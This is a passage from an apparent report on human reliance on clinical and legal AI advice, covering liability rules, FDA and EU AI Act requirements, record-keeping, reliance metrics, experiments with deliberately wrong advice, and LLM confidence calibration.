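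### Following advice to avoid a lawsuit

Most physicians in Mansi and Riedl's study thought the legal risk lay in following a system they disagreed with. The juror experiments suggest that disregarding the system can be the greater legal risk, at least for radiologists.

A radiologist may be 98% sure that a spot flagged by the software is harmless. If she dismisses it and is wrong, roughly three in four jurors might side against her. If she orders another scan, the patient worries for a few weeks and someone has to pay for the scan, but a lawsuit is very unlikely, so she orders it. Doctors who all act this way will order fifty scans to find one cancer. That may be worthwhile for some cancers and not for others, but fear of a lawsuit encourages doctors to scan in both cases. Bernstein calls this a risk of "defensive medicine" in Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*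 (2026).

A doctor who follows a false flag even though she thinks it is wrong is overrelying on the system by the usual definition, but she doesn't overtrust it. Training her to be more sceptical or explaining the advice better would therefore not change what she does. It would probably help more if she could get a quick second opinion from a colleague, and if her hospital supported her when she rejects advice for good reasons. Hospitals can look for the problem by having doctors record a provisional view before they see the advice. If follow-up scans increase mainly among patients whose scans the doctors had initially judged clear, and few of the follow-up scans find anything, fear of liability is one likely cause.

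Neither experiment covered the opposite mistake, in which a radiologist follows a false alarm and an unnecessary operation harms the patient. Jurors might judge that harshly too.

### The proposed liability shield

In October 2026, the AMA published a framework that divides liability for patient harm from clinical AI among physicians, developers and health systems. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which determine who covers the cost of a lawsuit. In November, the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Claims would instead go to the manufacturer or vendor, and to hospitals, insurers and others who had required the product's use. AI companies would have to carry enough liability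 insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

The case for the shield follows from Elish's argument. Doctors often can't inspect the software and sometimes can't refuse to use it, so liability should fall on those who can improve it. Bettelheim also cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than vendors, health systems or regulators. Without a change in the law, juries may keep blaming doctors out of habit.

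But there are good arguments against it. People check advice less when they have less to gain from checking, as Vasconcelos and colleagues found in their maze experiments, and a doctor who can't be sued for following the software has one less reason to check. Patients might also find it harder to get compensation. A claim against a developer means proving a fault inside an opaque model, and the Alabama case shows that a licence can defeat such a claim. If the law protected the doctor and the licence protected the developer, the patient might get nothing. The AMA's insurance requirement would ensure that a developer can pay, but the patient would still have to establish that the developer is liable.

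The words "as intended" cause another difficulty. Many developers state that doctors should review each recommendation before acting on it. A doctor who accepted a wrong one without review has not used the product as intended, so the shield might not cover her, even if she had no time for a review.

The shield could also make defensive medicine worse. It would protect a doctor who follows bad advice, but it might not protect one who rejects good advice, because her own decision would have injured the patient, not a fault in the product. Accepting all of the software's advice would then be the safest legal choice. A narrower law could avoid some of this by protecting doctors from liability for faults they couldn't realistically have found, such as a missing test result that the software didn't display, and by treating reasonable rejection of advice the same as reasonable acceptance.

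The AMA's other policies point towards a narrower rule of this kind. Fierce Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage* reports that in June 2026 the AMA opposed using autonomous or semi-autonomous AI as a substitute for physicians. According to its own summary, the AMA also called for decision support that gives physicians information they can understand and evaluate. It is hard to insist both that physicians make the decision and that they should rarely be held responsible for it, unless their responsibility depends on what they were able to evaluate.

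### What US rules ask of designers

Since 2016, US law has excluded some decision support software from the definition of a medical device, which spares its developers the FDA's device rules. The software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information such as patient records, test results and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision and does not replace or direct her judgement.
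4. It enables her to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

Under the first criterion, software like that in Bernstein's experiments is always a device, however well it explains its output. The third criterion allows a ranked list of treatments. Since the January 2026 revision, the FDA also doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

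The fourth criterion matters most for interface design. The FDA recommends that developers state who should use the software, which patients it is for, and what data it needs, and explain in plain language how they built and tested it. For each patient, the software should show which data are missing or unexpected. It should first present the information that matters most for the decision and keep further detail available, to avoid overloading the user. The guidance isn't binding, and developers may meet the criterion in other ways.

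Software for urgent decisions can't meet the requirement that users be able to review the basis for its recommendations, because the FDA believes they have too little time to do so and are more prone to automation bias. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack may escape device regulation, while one that estimates the risk for the next 24 hours does not. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA has still not defined when a decision becomes "time-critical".

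A developer can meet the fourth criterion with information that nobody reads. The law is about what the software is intended to enable, and the FDA says only that developers may "in some cases" need usability tests. A doctor with a full waiting room may never open the page that describes the training data. After a mistake, the developer can point to that page as proof that she could have checked, which puts her back in the moral crumple zone. Developers should therefore give real users a mix of right and wrong recommendations and test whether they find the errors in the time they have on a normal day.

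### What EU rules ask of designers

The EU's AI Act applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law, and AI in medical devices that an outside body must approve. Research tools for lawyers in private practice generally don't count as high-risk.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system, such as hospitals and courts, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This comes closer to the conditions for real control than the US criteria do, since an override function is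 of little use to a junior doctor who lacks the authority to use it. But the Act sets no minimum time for reviewing each case.

None of these duties applies yet, because an amending regulation postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, including those in courts, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their developers substantially modify them, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

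Article 86 of the Act also gives some people a right to an explanation. Someone seriously affected by a decision can ask the organisation that made it what part a high-risk system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, such as those in courts and emergency triage, but not medical devices in general. It is uncertain whether anyone can use it yet. The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the definition of high-risk systems, which is in the postponed sections.

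A court or hospital can give such an explanation only if it knows what the user did with the system's output. A litigant can't tell from a description of how the model works whether the judge followed its output.

### Recording disagreement

A useful record lets someone who wasn't there work out what the user knew at the time, and lets the organisation find out later who was right. For that it needs to contain:

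- what the system displayed, including its version and any error rate on the screen
- which data the system used and which were missing
- the user's own view before she saw the advice, if the design asks for one
- what she finally did and, in a few words, why
- what turned out to be correct, added when this is known.

For a brain scan, the user's part of the entry might read: "No bleed on first read. Looked again at flagged area, movement blur. No bleed." That takes about ten seconds to dictate and would document the second look that made such a difference to the mock jurors. The software can fill in the display, the version and the data by itself. Article 12 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and organisations will have to keep the logs for at least six months. Negligence claims are often filed later than that, so hospitals will want to keep the logs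 longer.

The same record can be used against the person who made it. A physician in Mansi and Riedl's study feared that a lawyer would go through logged rejections, and the fear is reasonable because lawsuits come from the worst cases. Suppose that software flags 1,000 scans in a year and that radiologists reject 400 of the flags, 390 of them correctly. Their rejections were right 97.5% of the time, but a court will see only one of the ten mistakes. The hospital can put that case in context only if it has followed up all 400. To learn from the log, it also has to follow up the 600 flags that radiologists accepted, because otherwise it won't find out when they were wrong to follow the software's advice.

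Many systems ask for a reason only when the user disagrees with a recommendation. Disagreeing then requires writing a sentence, while agreeing takes one click, which gives a tired user an incentive to agree that is unrelated to the patient. A better design is to ask for a reason in a random sample of all cases and whenever rejecting the recommendation could have serious consequences.

When a doctor disagrees with the software, the disagreement should be recorded in the patient's file with the other facts of the case, because patients have a legitimate interest in knowing that software found something their doctor dismissed. Hospitals sometimes consider leaving disagreements out, which would protect doctors at the expense of patients. Analysis of patterns across many cases is better kept in a separate safety review, which managers may not use to rank or discipline staff. US federal law keeps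 some material confidential when a hospital collects it for a patient safety organisation, but this protection doesn't cover the medical record itself. Users should know before they start which of their entries a court could see.

If users come to see the log as a threat, they will start giving stock phrases such as "clinical judgement" as their reasons, or repeating the same sentence across dozens of cases. They may also reject the software's advice far less often after a lawsuit or a new performance report, even though the software is no more accurate. If that happens, the hospital should check whether doctors are accepting more wrong advice, and ask them in confidence what they would have done without the log.

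## Measuring whether users rely on the system when they should

A hospital that suspects its doctors of accepting too much wrong advice can check by recording what they thought before they saw the system's advice, what the advice was and what they finally decided. This is better than the easiest measures, which are how often users agree with the system and how much they say they trust it. Both can mislead.

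### Why agreement and trust are not enough

How often users agree with a system, or change their minds after seeing its advice, does not show whether they rely on it when they should. Suppose that two doctors read the same 200 scans as normal or abnormal, with software that is right in 160 of them. Before seeing the advice, each doctor is right in 150 cases. Each then changes her mind in 40 cases and ends up agreeing with the software in 170, or 85%. The first doctor changes her mind mostly when the software is right, so her right answers rise to 166 and her accuracy goes from 75% to 83%. The second changes her mind mostly when the software is wrong, so her right answers fall to 142 and her accuracy to 71%. Eight of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed nevertheless reported agreement rates.

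The two doctors differ in final accuracy, but the first doctor has the same final accuracy as someone who accepts every answer from software that is right 83% of the time.

Trust questionnaires have a different weakness, because they predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's questionnaire scores explained about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) found that dermatologists who trusted an AI more were more likely to correct their mistakes on its advice, but also more likely to abandon a right answer because of it. A redesign that raises trust scores could therefore increase overreliance. Questionnaires are still useful for finding out why people avoid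 a system.

### The eight combinations

In the usual test, the user records a first judgment, sees the advice and then makes a final decision. Each of the three can be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. The table shows how the first doctor's 200 cases divide among them, next to real counts from Küper and colleagues' experiment. In that experiment, 223 dermatologists each viewed 24 sets of skin lesion images. They rated each lesion from definitely benign to definitely malignant, then saw a simulated AI's rating and could revise their own. The researchers told them that the AI was 80% accurate, and set it to be wrong in five of the 24 cases.

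| First judgment | Advice | Final decision | What happened | First doctor (200 cases) | Dermatologists in Küper and colleagues (5,352 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | The advice confirmed a right answer | 120 | 2,847 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The user dropped a right answer that the advice supported | 0 | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The advice corrected a mistake | 28 | 139 |
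| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The user kept a mistake despite right advice | 12 | 1,245 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The user held firm against wrong advice | 18 | 487 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The advice misled the user | 12 | 82 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The user found the answer without help from the advice | 0 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The user and the system were both wrong | 10 | 543 |

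The best evidence of whether a user can tell good advice from bad comes from cases in which either the user's first judgment or the advice is right, but not both. If both are right, the user has no reason to change anything, and if both are wrong, nothing on the screen indicates the right answer. Schemmer and colleagues introduced two measures in 2023 that use only the cases in which one is right and the other is wrong.

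**Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the user switches to the right answer, counting only cases where the user's first judgment was wrong and the AI's advice was right. The first doctor had 40 such cases and switched in 28, so her score is 28 ÷ 40 = 0.70.

**Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases with a correct first judgment and wrong advice in which the user keeps that judgment. A user who does so in 18 of 30 such cases scores 18 ÷ 30 = 0.60.

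If nothing else changes, the two scores determine what the advice did to her accuracy:

Change in right answers = (relative AI reliance × cases with a wrong first judgment and right advice) − ((1 − relative self-reliance) × cases with a right first judgment and wrong advice)

For the first doctor, this is (0.70 × 40) − (0.40 × 30) = 28 − 12 = 16. Her right answers rise from 150 to 166, or from 75% to 83%. That is also better than the software's 80%, which is possible because she and the software make some of their mistakes in different cases.

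The gain of 16 is the difference between the 28 wrong judgments that the software corrected and the 12 right ones that it overturned. If overturning those 12 caused missed cancers, and the 28 corrections only prevented unnecessary follow-up scans, patients might have been better off without the software. Testers should therefore count missed diagnoses and false alarms separately.

Neither score means much without the other, because a doctor who accepts all of the software's advice has a relative AI reliance of 1 and a relative self-reliance of 0, and one who ignores it has the reverse. Design changes can also move the scores in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance. A combined score can rise even when one of the two doesn't improve.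 *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, but people overrode wrong advice no more often (37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without).

### What the dermatologists' numbers show

The dermatologists had a relative AI reliance of only 10% (139 of 1,384 cases) and a relative self-reliance of 86% (487 of 569). Their accuracy rose from 63.9% to 64.9%, but it would have reached 79% if they had accepted all of the advice.

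The dermatologists seem to have seldom changed their minds, whether the advice was right or wrong. They gave up a right judgment for wrong advice in 14% of cases, and a wrong judgment for right advice in 10%, so their self-reliance of 86% doesn't show that they were good at spotting bad advice. Küper and colleagues did find that the dermatologists moved their ratings slightly further towards right advice than towards wrong advice.

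The scoring may also make the dermatologists look more stubborn than they were. The researchers counted a rating for a malignant lesion as right only if it was above 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. A dermatologist who first rated a melanoma at 20 and moved to 55 after seeing the advice was still counted as wrong. For ratings like these, researchers often also report the weight of advice, which is the change in the user's rating divided by the gap between her first rating and the system's. If the AI's rating was 80, this dermatologist moved 35 of 60 points, a weight of 0.58. The average weight in the experiment was only about 0.1.

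The definition of overreliance can matter even more than the scoring. Ten of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review use an older approach, which counts every wrong final decision after wrong advice as overreliance. By that definition, the dermatologists overrelied in 625 of 1,115 cases, or 56%. But in 543 of those 625 cases, they had been wrong before they saw the advice. Counting only cases in which the advice overturned a right judgment, the figure is 82 of 569, or 14%. To interpret an overreliance rate, such as one in a vendor's brochure, readers need to know which cases it is a share of.

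The lower figure is also flawed because it leaves out cases in which wrong advice confirmed a wrong first judgment. On a ward, an unsure doctor might have ordered another test if the software hadn't agreed with her. A two-step evaluation can't detect this harm if it doesn't let participants order tests.

The labels in this literature can also be confusing. Some researchers, including Küper and colleagues, call switching from a wrong judgment to correct advice "beneficial overreliance", although it is appropriate reliance under the usual definition.

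### Experiments with wrong advice

The best-known early result with doctors and AI is the 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which even the most experienced radiologists graded fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Sánchez adds that the first ten suggestions were always right, to make the supposed AI credible, which helps to explain the size of the effect. Radiologists with moderate experience then graded 81.3% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 24.8% when it was wrong, little better than beginners.

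A more recent trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether doctors with training in AI resist wrong advice from an LLM. In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan randomly divided 44 physicians into two equal groups. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual reference sources. One group got the recommendations unchanged. For the other group, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six.

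Three physicians graded the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The group with unchanged advice scored 84.9% and the group with seeded errors 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with unchanged advice and 76.1% in the group with seeded errors. These averages cover all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the errors didn't affect scores in the other three cases, they lowered the score in the three with errors by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

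The trial shows that a 20-hour course did not make these physicians immune to wrong advice. It doesn't show that the course was useless, because no untrained physicians took part, as Sánchez points out. Nor was there a group without access to ChatGPT, so the physicians who got seeded errors may or may not have done worse than they would have without it. (A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy with 72 AI-trained physicians.)

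*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians notice that a system is faulty when they see how their patients fare. It reports two experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician saw 60 patients with an invented disease, one at a time, decided whether to give each one an invented drug, and then learned whether the patient had recovered. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless.

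In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whether or not they were labelled "highly sensitive". Physicians treated 89% of the patients with that label and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating for both was 50. In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was zero. Physicians still gave it to 78% of one group and 37% of the other, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2.

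Acting on the labels may have produced evidence that seemed to confirm them. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, a physician would see about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover but only 14 of the other 30, because fewer of the others got the drug. She could discover that the labels were wrong only by comparing treated patients across the two groups. A hospital that judges a system by its own outcome records can be misled in the same way.

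Physicians who rated the AI as more reliable did not follow the labels more closely, which is another reason not to measure reliance by questionnaire. People often overrate a treatment when most patients recover anyway, and every patient had a label, so the experiments can't show how much the AI contributed to the false belief that the useless drug worked. The difference between the two groups of patients is better evidence of the AI's influence.

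Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable in both experiments. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the system had been tested. This is a good defence of their first few decisions, but a weaker defence of the ratings they gave after 60 patients.

Lower trust in wrong advice doesn't necessarily lead people to reject it. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a pilot study in which 59 nurses and nine physicians each judged 21 AI recommendations about short written cases, 11 of them deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated it for trust, transparency and how likely they were to act on it. They then learned whether it was right. On a seven-point scale,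 they rated wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than right ones, yet they accepted half of the wrong ones (374 of 748). They also failed to accept 16% of the right ones (112 of 680), though they ran out of time in some of these cases.

The averages can't show that participants recognised the errors and accepted them anyway. Some participants may have spotted an error and rejected the advice while others noticed nothing.

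All of these experiments tested advice that appeared on the screen, but a system can also mislead users by showing nothing. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers in the English health service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers typically found 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. A test that counts reliance only when an alert appears would miss these errors. For systems that flag problems, testers should treat the absence of a flag as advice that nothing is wrong.

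### Why the results differ

Taken at face value, the results show that the dermatologists hardly followed the AI's advice, while the nurses accepted half of its mistakes. Choudhury and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the participants and their tasks, since the dermatologists were specialists judging images in their own field, while the other group was mostly nurses reading short primary care cases.

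Part of the difference comes from how the researchers counted. Choudhury and colleagues didn't ask participants for a judgment before showing them the advice, so their 50% includes cases in which the participant would have been wrong without it. The closest figure for the dermatologists is 56%, the share of wrong-advice cases in which their final answer was wrong. The studies differ more clearly when the advice was right. The dermatologists' final answer was wrong in 30% of those cases, while the nurses and physicians didn't accept 16% of the right recommendations.

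Expertise probably matters as well. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of 12 studies, found that AI advice improved accuracy least among dermatologists and most among non-specialists. Among Küper and colleagues' participants, those with more years in dermatology trusted and relied on the AI less. But this scepticism did not make them better at choosing which advice to take. Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point, about as much as that of colleagues with five years' experience or less.

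People also need something to compare the advice with. A dermatologist can look at the lesion again and draw on what she has seen before. The physicians treating an invented disease had only the label and the recoveries, and they could learn from the recoveries only if they kept careful count.

Asking users to record a judgment before they see the system's advice may itself reduce reliance, because people who have committed to an answer can be reluctant to abandon it. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used this procedure, so their results may not apply to a product that shows its advice immediately. Comparing users with a second group that works without the system avoids this problem and shows whether wrong advice makes people less accurate on average, but it doesn't show which individual judgments the advice changed.

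Some of what these experiments measure may have little to do with AI. Sánchez cites a study in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice but attributed it to either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. A hospital that replaces a colleague's second opinion with software should therefore compare the two rather than assume that doctors check a colleague's advice more carefully.

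### From the test to the ward

The advice in these experiments was wrong far more often than users would tolerate in practice. The share of wrong advice was 21% for the dermatologists, 30% in the main part of the mammography experiment, 52% in the nurses' pilot and at least half for the physicians with seeded errors. Experimenters do this because wrong advice has to occur often enough to measure. The first doctor's relative self-reliance rests on only 30 of her 200 cases, and with software that is right 95% of the time she would have had seven or eight. (How many cases a test needs is a matter for the testing stage.)

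Frequent errors could bias the results in either direction. They may make people more alert, so that they catch more errors in the test than they would on the ward, or make the task so confusing that people stop checking. Such experiments are safer for comparing designs than for predicting how many errors users will miss in a clinic.

The two reliance scores help show the effect of a lower error rate. Suppose the software is right 95% of the time and the first doctor behaves as before. In 800 cases, its advice would lead her to correct 133 mistakes and abandon 12 correct judgments, raising her accuracy from 75% to 90%. Now suppose she stops checking because the software is so seldom wrong, and her relative self-reliance drops from 0.60 to zero. Her accuracy would still be 88%. A hospital that tracked only overall accuracy would hardly notice that she no longer catches any of the software's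 mistakes. It might also overlook that she is less accurate than the software, mainly because she rejects correct advice in 57 cases.

Another problem is that simulated advice may not fail on the same cases as a real system. Seven of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used a simulated AI. Küper and colleagues chose at random which cases their AI would get wrong, regardless of difficulty. A real system may fail mostly on cases that doctors also find hard. If so, when the advice was wrong, the doctor's first judgment would more often be wrong too. Relative self-reliance leaves out those cases, so it could look excellent while patients in them came to harm. Testers can reduce this risk by using errors that the real system has made on past cases.

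Written cases are also easier to run than consultations, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on LLM advice comes from written cases or other structured tasks. In a written case, someone has already selected the facts. With a real patient, a doctor can ask another question, repeat the examination or call a colleague, but she may have a full waiting room and she knows that a mistake could hurt someone.

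Evidence from real care is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which researchers compared the notes of physicians with and without the chatbot's help. The notes were almost indistinguishable, which the researchers take as evidence that the physicians weren't copying the chatbot's assessments. This is reassuring but weak evidence about reliance, because if the chatbot mostly agreed with the physicians, their notes would look alike whether or not they checked its work. The comparison also doesn't separate cases where the chatbot's advice was right from cases where it was wrong.

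There is even less evidence about lawyers and judges. Only one of the 22 experiments in the review used a task from the courts, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, and its participants were online crowd workers. The method is easy to apply to legal questions with clear answers. For example, a lawyer can record whether she thinks a precedent is still good law, look at the research tool's answer and then make her final decision. For questions on which competent lawyers disagree, a panel would have to settle the right answer before the test and drop the cases it can't agree on.

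Generated text is harder to sort into the eight combinations, because users rarely accept or reject all of it. Choudhury and colleagues cite research in which intensive care clinicians often followed only parts of an AI's treatment advice. Lawyers do much the same when they edit a draft. Testers can score each factual or legal claim separately, counting the false claims that remain in the final version and the correct ones that the lawyer removed or made worse.

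## Telling users how reliable the advice is

Users need some idea of which cases the system gets wrong in order to follow its correct advice and reject its wrong advice. A single figure for overall accuracy doesn't provide this information and can make their decisions worse.

Suppose a system is right in 93% of 900 common cases and 60% of 100 rare ones. That makes 837 + 60 = 897 right answers in 1,000, or 89.7%. A doctor who is right in 75% of the rare cases on her own sees the 89.7%, concludes that the system is better than she is, and follows it every time. Her accuracy in the rare cases drops from 75% to 60%. The 15 extra mistakes amount to a loss of only 1.5 percentage points over all 1,000 cases, but they all affect patients with rare conditions.

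Designers have six main ways to tell users about reliability, and can combine them.

| Format | How to compute it | What it assumes | How users misread it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | Share of right answers on a set of test cases | The user's cases resemble the test cases | As the chance that this particular answer is right |
| Confidence figure for the case | The model's own probability for its answer, or a number an LLM gives when asked | Of the answers with 80% confidence, about 80% are right | As proof, when the figure is high |
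| Record on similar past cases | Share of right answers among the past cases most like this one | The measure of similarity captures what makes a case hard | As precise, even if it comes from six cases |
| Agreement between models | Several models answer the question or rate the advice | The models make different mistakes | As several independent opinions |
| Warning of an unfamiliar case | Distance between this case and the training data | The system mostly fails on unfamiliar cases | As approval, when no warning appears |
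| Training on typical failures | Developers collect known mistakes and show them to users in advance | Future mistakes will resemble past ones | As a complete list |

### Overall accuracy

An overall accuracy figure helps a hospital compare products, but it depends on the mix of cases. In a specialist clinic where half the patients have rare conditions, the invented system would be right only 76.5% of the time. Accuracy also varies between areas of law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 LLMs without internet access on 305 multiple-choice questions. On average, they got 81% right in labour law but 71% in procedural and administrative law.

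Users often make little use of an AI's stated accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) told 27 people that an AI had been right about 76% of the time on visual puzzles. The participants solved 37.0% alone and 49.8% after seeing its answers, still well below the AI's accuracy. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025), clinicians reading prostate scans learned how accurate they, the AI and the two together had been in an earlier round. Their performance did not improve significantly, and they still did worse than the AI alone because they rejected too much correct advice. Error rates may have a separate use in helping a radiologist in front of a jury.

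### Checking a confidence figure

A confidence figure is useful only if it matches how often the system is right. To check its confidence calibration, testers take past cases with known answers that the developer did not use for training. They group the system's answers by confidence, then compare the average confidence in each group with the share of right answers. The usual summary is the expected calibration error:

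Expected calibration error = sum over all groups of (group's share of all answers × gap between its average confidence and its share of right answers)

Suppose a system gives 500 answers with 95% confidence, 300 with 80% and 200 with 60%. It gets 90% of the first group right, 80% of the second and 50% of the third. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 5, 0 and 10 points. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the answers gives an error of (0.5 × 5) + (0.3 × 0) + (0.2 × 10) = 4.5 points.

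A confidence figure can have a low calibration error and still not be useful. If the invented system displayed 90% confidence on every case, its calibration error would be only 0.3 points, because it is right 89.7% of the time. But the figure would be 30 points too high in every rare case, and the doctor couldn't use it to tell rare cases from common ones. Testers should therefore repeat the check for each type of case, and also check that right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. They need enough cases of each type, because in a group of 100 answers at 90% confidence, chance alone can move the share of right answers by about six points either way.

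Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, ran such a check on six LLMs that newer models have since replaced. Each model answered 100 exam questions in each of 20 medical specialties and rated its certainty from 0 to 100. Gemini 2.5 was nearly as accurate as GPT-5 (90.4% against 91.1%), but it was overconfident, so its calibration error was higher (9.4 points against 6.3). Calibration error varied even more between specialties, which a single pooled figure would not show. Averaged over the six models, the error was 4.1 points for skin conditions and 14.1 for social and preventive medicine.

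### Why an LLM's stated confidence may be wrong

A conventional classifier computes a probability for each possible answer, and its developer can correct these probabilities using known outcomes. An LLM asked how sure it is generates a number just as it generates other text, and that number isn't tied to how often its past answers were right. Boie and colleagues point out that different models may also use the scale differently, and that their calibration can drift, so testers need to recheck it after every update. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) adds that LLMs also express confidence through their wording. A user may see "70%" next to a paragraph that sounds certain.

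Some models give nearly every answer a high confidence score, so the score does almost nothing to help a nurse find the wrong ones. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure*, a test of four older models, between 88% and 94% of the wrong answers had a confidence score of 8 or more.

Other models' confidence is reasonable on most cases and badly off on a few. The model in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) was mostly underconfident, with 75% to 85% confidence on types of case where it was always right. But when signs of moderate Alzheimer-type disease conflicted with signs of depression, it was 72.8% confident and 44.4% accurate. This result comes from only nine answers, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. The gap is still worrying, because doctors are most likely to want advice when the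 signs conflict. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites evidence that the calibration of medical models also gets worse when cases differ from the training data. Buyers can't count on published studies to have checked calibration, because only a minority report it, according to the review *Large language models in healthcare*.

### Whether confidence figures improve decisions

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with answers from a simulated AI that was right half the time. Each answer was labelled high, medium or low confidence. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label matched the answer (high for right, low for wrong), but by only 2 points when the label was reversed. People followed wrong answers labelled high confidence, and those who had started with a wrong answer mostly kept it when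 the AI's right answer was labelled low confidence.

The 20 points probably overstate what a real system could achieve, because the researchers counted every confident mistake as miscalibration. Even a perfectly calibrated system is wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives at 90% confidence.

A good confidence figure also helps only if the user can do better than the system when its confidence is low. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people followed confident advice more often than unconfident advice but made no better decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. The doctor in the invented example benefits from a warning on rare cases because she is right in 75% of them. If she were right in only 50%, the warning would lead her to replace advice that is right 60% of the time with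 her own less accurate judgment. She would need a colleague's help or another test, and the warning should include instructions for getting it.

Whether showing probabilities helps users also depends on the task. Cohen and colleagues compared ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 60% of the time. On visual puzzles, people who saw the AI's probability for each possible answer corrected 37.5% of its mistakes, more than with any other format, though the differences could be due to chance. On questions from the US law school admission test, people who saw the probabilities got 47.0% right, no better than the 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer. In both tasks, people failed to correct most of the wrong advice.

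### The record on similar cases

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) argues that doctors need to see how the system has performed on cases like the current one. It draws on an experiment with 272 participants and five formats, in which showing the system's record on similar cases improved decisions but stating its overall accuracy did not. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) evidently describes the same experiment in more detail, and the details make the result less clear-cut.

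The participants were lay people who used facts such as age, education and type of employer to guess whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000. After each guess, they learned whether they were right. The AI was right in 80% of cases.

| What participants saw | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer and its overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| The answer and its confidence in this case | 82.5% |
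| The answer, its overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. People shown the plain confidence figure therefore did at least as well as those shown the record on similar cases. Those shown the record did 2.5 points better than those shown only the answer, but with about 55 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

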